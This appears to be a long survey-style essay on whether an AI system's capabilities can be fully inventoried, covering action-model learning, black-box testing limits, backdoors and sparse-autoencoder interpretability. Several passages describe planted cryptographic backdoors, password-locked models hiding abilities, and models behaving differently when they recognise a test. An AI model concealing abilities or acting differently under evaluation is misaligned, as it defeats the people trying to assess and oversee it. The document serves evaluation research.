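If neither of these things goes wrong, the cautious model allows every step of the run that solved the new problem at least 1 − ε of the time, so the planning software can find that run or a better one.

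Stern and Juba's count is slightly too low, because a precondition can require either value of a two-valued variable or ignore it. With three options instead of two, the same argument gives about 26,500 runs. The correction is small because the number of runs depends on the logarithm of the number of possible models.

### What "approximately complete" leaves out

Like any PAC guarantee, this one covers only problems drawn from the same distribution as the runs, and the failures it allows, up to 5 percent, can include every problem of a rare kind. A problem that comes up once in a million runs has about a 2 percent chance of appearing among 22,000. The guarantee can therefore hold even if the inventory omits the agent's ability to solve that problem, as it probably will, and even if the problem is a dangerous one.

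The 5 percent can also mislead someone who wants to know what the agent cannot do. When the software finds no plan, either the problem has no solution or the model is too cautious. Let μ be the share of problems that the agent can solve, and suppose the model fails on a share ε of those. Then Bayes' rule gives

P(solvable | no plan) = εμ / (1 − (1 − ε)μ)

If half of all problems are solvable, 4.8 percent of the model's negative answers would be wrong. If 90 percent are solvable, 31 percent would be wrong. To bring that figure down to 5 percent, the tester would have to reduce ε to about 0.006, which takes about 188,000 runs.

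The records also come from a person or program that may have failed to solve many solvable problems. In that case, Stern and Juba's guarantee covers only the problems that the original planner could solve. An inventory based on a poor planner's runs has the same weakness as a test with poor elicitation.

### Actions with parameters

In the truck example, moving from A to B and moving from B to C are separate actions, and a run that includes one provides no evidence about the other. With 100 places, there would be 9,900 moves. Juba, Le and Stern (2021), in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, replace them with a single action, "move a truck from one place to another", whose parameters stand for the truck and the two places. Every recorded move then provides evidence about all the others.

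The number of runs needed no longer depends on the number of objects. It is enough to have

m ≥ (1/ε)(2K ln 3 + ln(1/δ))

where K counts the ways in which an action's parameters can fill the blanks in a property. In their version of the truck example, "truck at place" fits the move in two ways, since the place could be the origin or the destination. It fits loading and unloading in one way each. "Package on truck" fits only loading and unloading, again in one way each. That makes K = 6, and with ε and δ at 0.05 the tester needs 324 runs, whether there are three places or 3,000. The calculation leaves out "package at place", which the example also uses. Including it would raise K to 8 and the number of runs to 412.

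In practice, far fewer runs can be enough. On twelve standard planning domains, the method always recovered the real action model from at most two runs. One run can include many uses of the same action, but the bound has to cover much less favorable cases.

Juba and colleagues also proved that the cautious model allows every plan that can be proved safe from the records. A better algorithm therefore could not produce a longer list of guaranteed abilities from the same runs; that would require more evidence or stronger assumptions.

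The 324 runs are enough only if different parameters always stand for different objects. Suppose an agent's action takes two doors as parameters, and someone applies it with the same door for both. If the door opens, an observer cannot tell whether the action opens the first door, the second or both. Juba and colleagues describe an extended method that handles such cases by creating substitute actions, but their number can grow exponentially with the number of unresolved cases.

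Other researchers have relaxed the assumption that an action always has the same effects. Driving a truck, for example, moves every package on board and no others. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (2024) extends the cautious approach to such effects, again with a bound on the number of runs. The method in *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (2026) chooses its own experiments and needed fewer samples than earlier methods in tests that included a robot arm.

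### A cautious model and a generous one

A failed attempt can show that a precondition is necessary, but a successful one can't. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (Aineto and Scala, 2024) uses both kinds of attempt to maintain two models, one sound and one complete. The sound model is essentially Stern and Juba's cautious model. The complete model assumes as few preconditions as the evidence allows and permits any result that is possible under at least one model consistent with the evidence.

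Take the action "pick up the package at B", and suppose it has succeeded once, with the truck and the package both at B. The cautious model requires both facts, while the generous model so far requires neither. Two failed attempts can settle the matter:

1. The agent tries with the truck at A and the package at B, and fails. The only fact on the cautious list that did not hold was "truck at B", so the generous model adds it as a precondition.
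2. The agent tries with the truck at B and the package at C, and fails. The generous model adds "package at B".

The two models now agree, so the tester knows exactly when this action is possible and what it does. Unlike a PAC bound, this guarantee does not depend on how often each problem comes up, and the tester can see when the learning is finished.

Until the models agree, candidate abilities fall into three groups. If a plan exists under the cautious model, the ability belongs on the inventory. If no plan exists even under the generous model, the agent lacks the ability. The rest are undecided, and the tester can design further experiments to settle them.

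All of this assumes that the vocabulary can express the true action model and that the records contain no errors. The method can sometimes detect when these assumptions are false. Suppose the robot fails to pick up the package whenever its battery is low, but the vocabulary does not mention the battery. Two tests with the same description may then have different results, one a success and the other a failure. No action model fits both results, so no candidates remain. But if the battery was full in every test, the two models could agree completely and both be wrong about a robot with a low battery.

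Aineto and Scala compared the two models in four standard planning domains, using attempts they had withheld from learning. The cautious model never accepted an impossible step but rejected some possible ones, and the generous model did the reverse. The generous model was usually more accurate overall with little evidence, but the cautious one often overtook it later. The original domains were too easy for this comparison, since the runs showed hardly anything new after the second problem, so Aineto and Scala added parameters to the actions.

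### Discovering abilities without a list of actions

What an agent achieves also depends on how it plans, so Verma and colleagues look for abilities directly instead of starting from its keystrokes. Their algorithm needs a vocabulary, access to the agent and a simulator in which the agent can act. It has four steps:

1. The tester gives the agent random tasks and records every situation it passes through.
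2. Software translates each situation into the vocabulary and removes consecutive repeats. Every remaining change from one description to the next becomes a candidate ability.
3. The software replaces particular objects with parameters and merges candidates that then match.
4. For each candidate, the software works out the exact preconditions and effects by questioning the agent, much as Nayyar and colleagues did with the updated rover. It takes two possible descriptions, has the agent attempt a case in which they predict different results, and discards any description that conflicts with what happens.

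In the game based on *Zelda*, for example, one candidate change is the monster's disappearance. To test whether the monster has to be alive first, the software sets up a situation with a live monster next to the player and gives the agent the goal of reaching the same situation without the monster. If the agent succeeds, the software discards the version in which the monster must already be dead.

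The descriptions are easier to use than a list of keystrokes. In a study with 84 participants, one group read about six abilities the algorithm had discovered, and the other read about the keystrokes. Both groups then had to say how the agent could get from one situation to another. The group that read about the abilities answered faster and got more answers right.

Verma and colleagues prove that the list accounts for every change in the recorded runs and that every ability on it is real. Their fourth theorem also covers changes not yet recorded. As the number of random runs goes to infinity, the probability of discovering every ability the vocabulary can express approaches 1. The proof relies on the number of possible changes being finite. If each change the agent can bring about has some chance of appearing in a run, the chance that any of them remains unseen shrinks towards zero.

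The theorem depends on these assumptions:

- The same action in the same situation always has the same result.
- The tester can observe the whole situation.
- The environment does not change over time, and neither does the agent, since an update could add or remove abilities.
- The vocabulary can express the agent's abilities in terms of preconditions and effects.
- If two situations have the same description, the agent can get from either one to the other.
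- Every ability has a greater than zero chance of appearing in the random runs.

The fifth assumption, which Verma and colleagues call local connectivity, allows the vocabulary to leave out some details. The vocabulary for the *Zelda* game omits which way the player is facing, but this does no harm because the player can turn round. But if the vocabulary for a delivery robot with no charger omitted the battery, a robot with a flat battery would have the same description as a charged one but could not recharge, so an entry such as "can go to room B" would sometimes be false.

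The sixth assumption comes close to assuming the conclusion. For example, a password-locked model's hidden abilities have no chance of appearing if none of the random tasks contains the password, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that even infinitely many runs would reveal them.

### What a finite guarantee would need

A tester cannot use a theorem about infinitely many runs to decide when to stop. In Verma and colleagues' experiments, the initial record for each game and grid size came from the agent's solution to a single random game.

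A finite version needs one more assumption and the same reasoning as a test of a hundred abilities at once. Suppose that the agent can bring about L different changes, and that each one appears in a run with probability at least p. The chance that n independent runs miss at least one of the changes is then at most L(1 − p)^n. To keep this below δ, it is enough to have

n ≥ ln(L/δ)/p

The delivery robot's vocabulary allows at most 132 changes. With δ at 0.05, the number of runs needed is as follows:

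| Lowest chance of a change appearing in a run | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 788 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 79,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 7.9 million |

These figures depend mostly on p, the unknown probability of the rarest change, which the tester is least likely to have seen. If a change has not appeared in 10,000 runs, its probability may be one in a million, or it may be zero because the agent cannot bring it about. An inventory has to distinguish between these two cases, but the tester cannot do so from the runs.

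With only 132 candidates, the tester can ask the robot to attempt every change instead of waiting for each to appear by chance. If the robot always acts the same way when given the same goal in the same situation, and Verma and colleagues' other assumptions hold, one attempt at each change would establish the complete inventory. This quickly becomes impossible for larger vocabularies. With 30 two-valued properties, there are more than 10^18 possible changes from one situation to another, so a tester has to rely on general descriptions of abilities that cover many situations.

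### When the same action can have different results

Robots sometimes drop things, and language models can respond differently to the same prompt. *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (Verma, Karia and Srivastava, 2023) describes QACE, a method that allows for such varying outcomes. The tester starts with the names of the agent's abilities, such as "pick up an item", and uses QACE to find out when each ability is available and what outcomes it may have.

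One of their agents is a robot that serves in a café. It can try to pick up an item if its arm is empty, its battery is charged, and it is in the same place as the item. In the example description, it ends up holding the item 70 percent of the time and runs out of charge 20 percent of the time. In the remaining 10 percent, nothing changes.

QACE compares descriptions that differ in a single property, but each query is now a policy, which tells the agent what to do in each situation. For example, a policy might tell a robot to pick up an item if its arm is empty, carry the item to the dishwasher if it is holding one, and put it down there. The robot follows the policy several times, because one attempt may not show every possible result. QACE first learns which results are possible, then estimates how likely each one is from how often it occurred.

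Here a learned model is complete if it allows every transition that the agent's true model allows. Verma and colleagues prove that QACE learns a complete model if its vocabulary contains every property the true model uses. If some properties are missing, the theorem guarantees only that the learned model is sound. For instance, if the vocabulary has no word for the battery, an attempt that drains it would look the same as one in which nothing happens. The estimated probabilities are certain to be correct only as the number of repetitions goes to infinity.

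On the four simulated agents that allowed a comparison, QACE needed at most 4 percent as many samples as one version of an earlier method, GLIB, to reach the accuracy at which that version levelled off. However, the researchers ran each policy only five times, and a result with a 1 in 100 chance of occurring has only about a 5 percent chance of appearing in five runs.

### PCML and language-model agents

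*Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities* (Bramblett, Karia and colleagues, 2025) introduces PCML, a method that removes the need to name the abilities in advance. PCML begins with random actions in a simulator and records which facts change. It turns each change into an intent, a result that the tester can ask the agent to bring about, such as "room 1 is clean", and adds the same intent for other objects of the same type.

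A description of an ability then records everything that may happen when the agent pursues the intent. In one example, a cleaning robot has a vacuum cleaner and is either charged or at its charger. Half the time it cleans the room but runs out of charge, and a quarter of the time it cleans the room and ends up at the charger. In the remaining quarter, it runs out of charge without cleaning the room.

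PCML also maintains two models. The pessimistic model makes predictions only for situations in which the agent has already pursued the intent. The optimistic model extends each observed pattern of results to every situation that has not shown a different pattern. PCML searches for a policy for which the two models make different predictions, has the agent follow it 25 times, and updates both models with the results. It stops when it reaches a time limit, two days in most of the experiments, or when 20 queries in a row have added nothing new, and returns the pessimistic model.

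Bramblett and colleagues call a model complete if it allows every transition in the observed data, so a list of everything the testers saw would qualify even if they had seen very little. They separately prove that if the vocabulary is adequate and the data contain every possible transition, the learned model allows exactly the transitions that the agent's true model allows. The estimated probabilities also become correct as the number of samples goes to infinity.

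Agreement between the two models is weaker evidence here than in Aineto and Scala's method, where actions always have the same result and one success shows everything an action does in that situation. Here results vary, so a result with a 1 in 100 chance will be missing from 25 attempts about 78 percent of the time, and both models will then leave it out. The proof that agreement implies correctness requires that every possible result has already occurred in the data, which a tester cannot check.

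The stopping rule provides little assurance on its own. If the 20 uneventful queries were independent draws from a fixed source, they would show with 95 percent confidence only that the next query has less than a 14 percent chance of revealing something new. This figure does not strictly apply, because the software chooses each query based on earlier results.

PCML's search worked better than choosing abilities at random. In a block-stacking domain, random testing needed 19 times as many attempts to produce an equally accurate model. In another, the agent could reach some situations only through a particular sequence of abilities, which PCML found consistently and random testing did not.

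Bramblett and colleagues also applied PCML to agents based on language models. In the first test, GPT-4.1-mini moved through a small grid with locked doors, a key and patches of lava. The vocabulary described positions only by quarter of the grid. When asked to go to the north-west quarter, the agent succeeded about 10 percent of the time and tended to pick up a key and open a door that it didn't need. It fetched a key from the south-west quarter 80 percent of the time when it started in the north-west, but failed when it started near the key.

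In the second test, Llama-3.1-8B chose actions for a simulated robot arm. The arm managed to put a green block on a yellow one about 6 percent of the time, and 40 percent of the time it picked up the whole tower instead. When the two blocks were close together, its vision system often mistook the yellow block for the green one.

Newer models have long since overtaken these small ones, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. They still show how much an inventory can depend on its success threshold. With a threshold of 5 percent, the inventory would include both "go to the north-west quarter" and "put green on yellow", and with a threshold of 50 percent it would include neither.

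PCML predicted the behaviour of both agents better than random testing did. The average gap between predicted and observed probabilities was about 60 percent smaller for the grid agent and 20 percent smaller for the robot arm. The arm's behaviour varied so much that each query revealed less.

An earlier version of PCML combined similar abilities into one description with parameters, as Juba and colleagues do for actions. It made poor predictions because the agents did not treat similar cases alike. The grid agent, for example, could pick up the key from some quarters but not from others with equivalent connections. Part of the inconsistency may come from the coarse vocabulary, since two positions in the same quarter can be quite different. But if an agent's abilities vary between cases that look equivalent, a tester cannot infer one from another, so each has to be tested separately. The number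 of tests then grows with the number of objects and situations, whereas 324 runs were enough for any number of places when one description could cover all similar cases.

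## Why black-box tests cannot give a worst-case guarantee

When many cases follow the same rule, a tester can learn about all of them from a few tests. Otherwise, a test result is evidence mainly about the case tested. Random sampling can still put an upper bound on how often a system does something on average, but a worst-case guarantee must hold for every input, so a single exception makes it false.

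### A short run of exceptions

Wu and colleagues proved that black-box tests cannot give a worst-case guarantee even for small, simple systems. Their systems are Boolean circuits, networks of logic gates that take n bits (zeros and ones) and output one bit. An output of 1 means the system fails on that input, and the tester wants to know how many of the 2^n inputs make it fail. The tester knows a limit on the number of gates, may choose each query based on earlier answers, and may use randomness.

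Let T be the number of queries and M the error the tester will accept in the count. Provided that the size limit is at least a certain multiple of n, no method can get within M of the true count with probability 2/3 for every permitted circuit if

T(2M + 1) ≤ 2^(n−2)

The proof imagines a game:

1. Someone tosses a coin. On heads, the circuit never fails. On tails, it fails on 2M + 1 consecutive inputs (reading each input as a binary number), starting at a random place.
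2. The tester makes T queries. As long as every answer is 0, the tester has no reason to choose different queries for one circuit than for the other, so adapting to the answers doesn't help.
3. Each query has a chance of about (2M + 1)/2^n of landing in the run. The condition keeps the total for all T queries to about 1/4. In about three quarters of games, the tester therefore sees only zeros, whichever way the coin fell.
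4. The tester now has to name a number. If it is M or less, it is too low by more than M for the circuit with 2M + 1 failures. If it is more than M, it is too high by more than M for the circuit with none.

The tester is therefore wrong in about 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8 of games, which is more than the permitted 1/3. Choosing a method at random doesn't help, because every method is wrong this often.

If n = 40, enough for five characters of plain text, and M = 10, there are about 1.1 trillion inputs, and the run contains 21 of them. Since 2^38 / 21 is about 13.1 billion, 13 billion queries are not enough to count the failures to within 10. The faulty circuit only has to check whether the input lies between two fixed numbers, which takes roughly a hundred gates. Moore's counting machines needed more states to go undetected in longer tests, but this exception fits within a size limit the tester already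 knows.

The 13 billion queries would still be useful. If the tester had drawn them at random and seen no failures, they could be 95 percent confident, by the rule of three, that at most about 250 of the 1.1 trillion inputs fail. But ruling out every failure means setting M to 0, and then even testing a quarter of all inputs is not enough.

For a language model with 10^100 possible prompts of 20 text fragments, the same formula would give a far larger limit of about 10^98 queries when M = 10. Wu and colleagues expect similar results to hold for neural networks and transformers, but they proved the theorem only for circuits.

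### When the exceptions are abilities

The argument also works if an output of 1 means that a model has succeeded at a task missing from its inventory, such as writing a working exploit. The circuit that always outputs 0 then represents a model without the ability, and the other circuit represents a model that shows it under 21 prompts. A tester who had seen 13 billion failures could not reliably tell the two models apart, so they could not rule out that some prompt would reveal the ability.

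Whether this matters depends on who might find the 21 prompts. A user who tried a billion prompts at random would have only about a 2 percent chance of finding one. But users don't choose prompts at random, and someone may know what kind of prompt to try.

The theorem also assumes that the tester recognises every success, which is unlikely for abilities that nobody has named.

### Why parity functions are easy to test

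Wu and colleagues point out that some kinds of system, such as parity functions, are much easier to test. A parity function outputs 1 if the number of ones in certain positions of the input is odd, and 0 if it is even. If the positions are the first and third, the input 100 gives 1 and 101 gives 0. For 40-bit inputs, there are 2^40 parity functions, one for each choice of positions.

Any two of these functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. At least one position is counted by one function and ignored by the other, and flipping the bit there changes only the first function's output. So if two inputs differ only in that bit, the functions agree on one and disagree on the other.

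A system that computes the wrong parity function thus has less than a one in a million chance of passing 20 random tests. A tester can also identify the function with 40 queries, because the output for an input with a single 1 shows whether the function counts that position. Those 40 answers determine the outputs for all 1.1 trillion inputs.

A class of functions can be simpler than the parity functions and still take far more tests to identify. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) discusses functions that output 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others. With 40-bit inputs there are 2^40 of these, the same as the number of parity functions. A standard measure of a class's complexity is its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which its functions can produce every possible pattern of outputs. It is 40 for the parity functions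 and 1 for the single-input functions. Yet a tester looking for the input that gives 1 would have to try about half of all inputs on average.

The difference is how much each answer reveals about other inputs. A well-chosen query about a parity function rules out half of the remaining candidates, while an output of 0 from a single-input function rules out only one. A finite test can support a worst-case claim only if some known structure links the tested cases to the untested ones.

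The tester also has to know that the structure holds exactly. A circuit could compute a parity function on all but 21 inputs, and the 40 queries would probably miss every exception. The circuit would also pass efficient tests of whether a function is *close* to a parity function, because it differs from one on so few inputs.

### Tests that the developer has already seen

Structure can also help a tester assess average performance when a model may have memorised the test. *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) studies a tester whose questions and answers the developer also had. A model could answer those questions correctly and follow the wrong parity function everywhere else. It would get full marks and be very close to a parity function, but be wrong about half the time.

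A self-corrector, a tool from research on program testing, can expose this. To find the value of the model's underlying parity function for an input x, the tester picks a random input r and flips the bits of x wherever r has a 1. The tester then runs the model separately on r and on the altered x, and adds the two outputs, counting 1 + 1 as 0. The sum is the function's value for x. The model never receives x itself, so a memorised answer for x doesn't affect the result.

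If the model differs from its underlying parity function on 1 percent of inputs, this answer is correct at least 98 percent of the time, and a majority vote over several values of r makes it more reliable. The tester can compare the corrected answers with the true ones. Talwar proves that this gives a good estimate of the model's error rate if the model is close to a parity function. The number of examples needed is roughly proportional to the number of bits. But the result is still an average, so a few exceptions could remain.

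Talwar proves that, for a model with no known structure, nobody can accurately measure even average performance from a test the developer has seen unless most real use consists of a small number of distinct questions. Some use is fairly concentrated. Talwar cites a finding that more than 30 percent of ChatGPT prompts fell into one of 66 tasks.

### Behaviour that is rare in tests and common in use

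A behaviour can be rare in tests but common in use, as when a company tests a self-driving car mostly in clear weather and sells it to someone who lives where it often snows. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how far this can mislead a tester. The symbols ε and δ have new meanings here:

- ε is the probability that a test input triggers the behaviour.
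- δ is the probability that an input in real use triggers it, and is larger than ε.
- m is the number of tests.
- L is the difference in average harm between inputs that trigger the behaviour and inputs that don't, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- η is the risk the tester will accept of never seeing the behaviour.

A passive tester draws m inputs at random from the test source and uses the results to estimate the average harm in use. Compare a safe system with one that differs from it only on triggering inputs. Whatever method the tester uses, the expected error for at least one of these systems is at least

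(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

The factor (1 − ε)^m is the chance that no test triggers the behaviour. When none does, the two systems give identical results, although the harm they do in use differs by at least δL. An estimate on the wrong side of the midpoint between the two levels of harm is off by at least δL/2. The tester cannot tell the systems apart, so the estimate will be on the wrong side half the time, and the average error is at least δL/4.

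For the car, suppose that it snows on 1 in 1,000 test drives and on half of the owner's drives. A faulty car fails on 80 percent of snowy drives and never otherwise, while a safe car never fails. Then ε = 0.001, δ = 0.5 and L = 0.8, and the faulty car fails on 40 percent of the owner's drives. After 100 test drives, the bound is

(0.5 × 0.8 / 4) × 0.999^100 ≈ 0.09

The tester's estimate of the failure rate will therefore be off by at least 9 percentage points on average for one of the cars. After 3,000 test drives, the bound falls to about half a percentage point.

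If each test has probability ε of triggering the behaviour, about ln(1/η)/ε tests are enough to trigger it at least once with probability 1 − η. For 95 percent confidence, this is about 3/ε, known as the rule of three. With ε = 0.001, 99 percent confidence takes 4,606 tests. At a given confidence level, the number of tests depends only on how rare the behaviour is in tests, not on how common it is in use.

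A tester who thinks of snow can simply test the car in snow. Srivastava therefore also considers an adaptive tester, who can choose any input and use earlier answers to decide what to try next. In this case the triggers are scattered so randomly that every new input has the same chance ε of being one, whatever the tester has learned so far. The chance that m tests find a trigger is then at most mε, and the expected error in the worst case is at least

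(εL/4)(1 − mε)

With the same ε and L and 100 tests, the bound is only about 0.02 percentage points. It is so much smaller because random scattering makes the behaviour just as rare in use as in tests. A behaviour can be rare for every tester but common in use only if real inputs have some feature that testers cannot reproduce.

### Hiding a behaviour with a secret key

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a dishonest developer can add a hidden behaviour, controlled by a cryptographic key, to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories). Someone with the key can change the model's output for any input by altering the input slightly. Without the key, no efficient black-box tester can find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ.

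"Efficient" means that the tester's computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the key's length, which rules out trying every key. The result relies on a standard but unproven assumption about digital signatures, on which much of internet security also depends. Srivastava uses a similar assumption to describe a system in which every input in real use triggers the behaviour (δ = 1), but an efficient tester without the secret can do almost no better than guess whether the system is safe.

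Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models are an informal version of this. A black-box inventory of a model from an untrusted developer therefore can't rule out an ability the developer has hidden.

Checking each input as it arrives can be easier than searching for every trigger in advance. Christiano and colleagues consider a defender who must decide whether a single given input is a trigger. The defender predicts the system's output from its behaviour on other, randomly chosen inputs, repeats this several times, and raises an alarm if most predictions differ from the actual output. The chance of a mistake is roughly proportional to the VC dimension of the class of functions the system belongs to, multiplied by the share of inputs on which the attacker changed the system's behaviour.

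This defence works only if the attacker's method has to succeed for a randomly chosen trigger. If the attacker could also choose the original function after seeing the trigger, the defender could do no better than chance, even with the single-input functions. The defender may also need an impractical amount of computing power. Christiano and colleagues prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence works for all circuits of moderate size. Even when the defence works, it protects a system in use but doesn't show that the system lacks the hidden ability.

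### Whether trained models are more regular

These proofs all rely on systems designed to defeat the tester. Srivastava acknowledges that the proofs don't show typical trained models behave this way. Training usually changes a model's responses to many prompts at once, so an ability that appeared under only 21 neighbouring prompts would be strange. If trained models are regular enough, ordinary tests may reveal more than the worst case suggests.

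Jones and colleagues offer some evidence that rare failures are easier to predict in language models than in Wu and colleagues' circuits. In those circuits, an input either always fails or never does, so the inputs that work give no warning of the ones that fail. Language models often do show warning signs, which is why Jones and colleagues could forecast rare behaviour from small tests. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual result. But Schwarzer and Niekum found that the method can fail on real user prompts.

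Arithmetic provides evidence on both sides. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, tested Qwen2.5 models on all 9,801 products of two numbers from 1 to 99. The smallest model made 4,412 errors, and 58 percent of them were off by a multiple of ten up to 100, which often happens when someone carries incorrectly. The largest made 141 errors, and 90 percent were off in this way. How often a problem appeared in a large body of web text also mattered less for the larger models. Sato concludes that larger models rely more on rules and less on memory, which would make success on one problem better evidence about others.

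Sato also found exceptions that nobody had planted. When told to give only the answer, GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, correctly multiplied every pair of numbers up to 126 but gave 10,314 for 127 × 82 instead of 10,414. It also correctly found the parity of every string of up to four bits but got the five-bit string 11000 wrong, so it did not follow the simple rule that would have made a few tests enough to cover every case.

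Sato calls the largest problem size up to which a model makes no errors its zero-error horizon. Because the tester tries every problem up to that size, the horizon is a worst-case result, but only for the prompt tested. Qwen2.5-3B's multiplication horizon was 15 with one prompt wording and 9 with another.

More recent models also answer similar questions inconsistently. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues gave 18 models 136 families of four closely related questions, all meant to be easy for people. The best five models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try, and each succeeded at least once in every family. But their estimated chance of answering all four questions in a family correctly four times each averaged only 85.8 percent.

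If those 16 attempts had been independent, with a 97 percent chance of success each, the chance of succeeding on all of them would have been about 61 percent. The failures were therefore concentrated in certain families, which is a kind of regularity. But a model that could solve a family still had about a one in seven chance of failing at least once in it. The test may exaggerate the problem, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Visual perception also accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, so the results show less about text.

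Most of this evidence concerns unexpected failures at things a model can usually do. An inventory is more likely to be incomplete because of unexpected successes, about which there is less evidence. Regularity across ordinary prompts also doesn't help much if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models can increasingly do this. Real use would then act as a trigger that nobody planted, with ε close to 0 and δ close to 1.

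A tester can state the assumption of regularity explicitly, for example that if the model has the ability, at least one in a million prompts from the test source will reveal it. Under that assumption, three million random prompts without a success would justify saying, with 95 percent confidence, that the ability is absent. But those prompts cannot justify the assumption itself, which needs support from elsewhere, such as knowledge of how the developer trained the model or an examination of its internals.

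## Whether looking inside a model can complete the list

A model has too many possible inputs to test them all, but its weights fit in one file. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop's drive. With the randomness switched off, that file and the program that runs it determine the model's response to every prompt. A tester who has both therefore has everything that determines what the model can do without tools.

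Examining a model's internals could also establish what black-box tests can't, a limit on the number of states the system can be in. An engineer who opens a turnstile and sees that its mechanism has only two positions can then prove it correct with three tests. A tester who could read a language model's weights that well might be able to show that no rare prompt brings out an unlisted ability.

A model's weights are difficult to read. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. They point out that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns, so the weights come with no documentation.

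### The plan to list every feature

In 2022, Anthropic's interpretability researchers suggested that a list of all of a model's features could support claims about everything the model might do. A feature is, roughly, a property that the model represents in its internal activity, for example that a text is in Arabic or mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. Someone with the full list could check each feature, and so replace a claim about endless inputs with a claim about a finite list. This plan, called enumerative safety, was appealing because it might reveal dangers that nobody had thought to test for.

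In the researchers' original plan, the list of features was only a first step. They then hoped to show, for example, that no deception feature takes part in certain computations. They did not expect to prove a model honest by finding no deception feature at all, since a model has to represent deception to follow the plot of a crime novel.

Listing features would be easy if each neuron represented exactly one. The researchers suspected that networks instead store more features than they have neurons, an arrangement they call superposition. Two neurons can hold three features if each feature is a direction in their joint activity:

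- feature A: (1, 0)
- feature B: (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature C: (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, the network multiplies the activity by that feature's direction, number by number, adds the results and treats a negative total as zero. If only A is present, the activity is (1, 0), and the readings are 1 for A and 0 for B and C. If A and B are both present, the activity is the sum of their directions, (0.5, 0.87), and A and B each read 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme works well when features rarely occur together, and most features are absent from most texts.

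### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover the features from the first one's activity. Researchers build a list of features, or dictionary, in five steps:

1. They run the model on a large body of text and record the activity at one layer. Each token gives a list of numbers, x.
2. An encoder computes a strength for each of N candidate features, where N is usually much larger than the number of entries in x:

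   aᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

   Here eᵢ is the direction the encoder looks for, and cᵢ sets how strong a match must be to count.
3. A decoder tries to rebuild the activity from those strengths, using a direction dᵢ of fixed length for each feature:

   x̂ = b + Σ aᵢdᵢ
4. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following sum small:

   ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ aᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activity. The second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. The researchers then read the passages in which each feature is strongest and name it. They can check the name by turning the feature up and watching how the model's output changes.

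The penalty leaves few features active at a time. In *Tracing Feature Circuits* (2026), the LessWrong user nuppal applies a closely related kind of network to GPT-2's attention mechanism and finds about 10 to 20 active features per token.

A dictionary's training favors reconstructions with low total strength, which need not use the model's own features. In the example with two neurons, the activity (0.5, 0.87) could come from A and B together or from a fourth feature pointing in that direction. Rebuilding it from A and B takes a total strength of 2, while a fourth feature would need a strength of only 1. If the combination is common enough, a dictionary with room for a fourth entry will tend to add one, whether or not the model uses the combination as a separate feature.

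### What the dictionaries leave out

The best-known attempt at a large dictionary is *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), in which Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60 percent of them in the largest dictionary. An inventory of the model's knowledge based on that dictionary would have missed about a dozen boroughs.

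The rebuilt activity may have left as much as 35 percent of the variance in the original unexplained. In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a Google DeepMind researcher notes that Anthropic's team speculated that the model might have orders of magnitude more features than the dictionary contained.

Even a small amount of unexplained activity can matter a lot. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when researchers replace the activity at one layer of a model with an autoencoder's reconstruction, the model usually predicts text about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, broadly agreed but replied that it is hard to find the right curve for converting prediction performance into computing power. If the estimate is even roughly right, the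 autoencoders captured a much weaker model than the one under study, and the abilities gained from the extra training may depend on the activity they missed.

A larger dictionary can split existing entries as well as add missing ones. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The Google DeepMind essay explains how such splitting can mislead. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes using three features for colour and three for shape. A dictionary with enough room could instead list all nine combinations, such as "red circle". In the extreme case, it could have one entry for every piece of text in the training sample, and its reconstruction would be perfect but explain nothing.

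Barez and colleagues list further problems with sparse autoencoders, including features that never activate, duplicate features, and features that change when training starts from a different random seed. If two autoencoders trained on the same model produce different sets of features, at least one set is not the definitive list.

A dictionary also depends on the text that researchers used to build it. Researchers may have all the weights, but they can observe the model's activity only by running it on an input. If a feature becomes active only after a secret password and the text never contains that password, the autoencoder has no examples of the feature to learn from. Rare features therefore pose the same sampling problem as rare abilities.

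### The change of priorities since 2025

Two of the leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole models. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress directly. Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team's main aim had long been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but it now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

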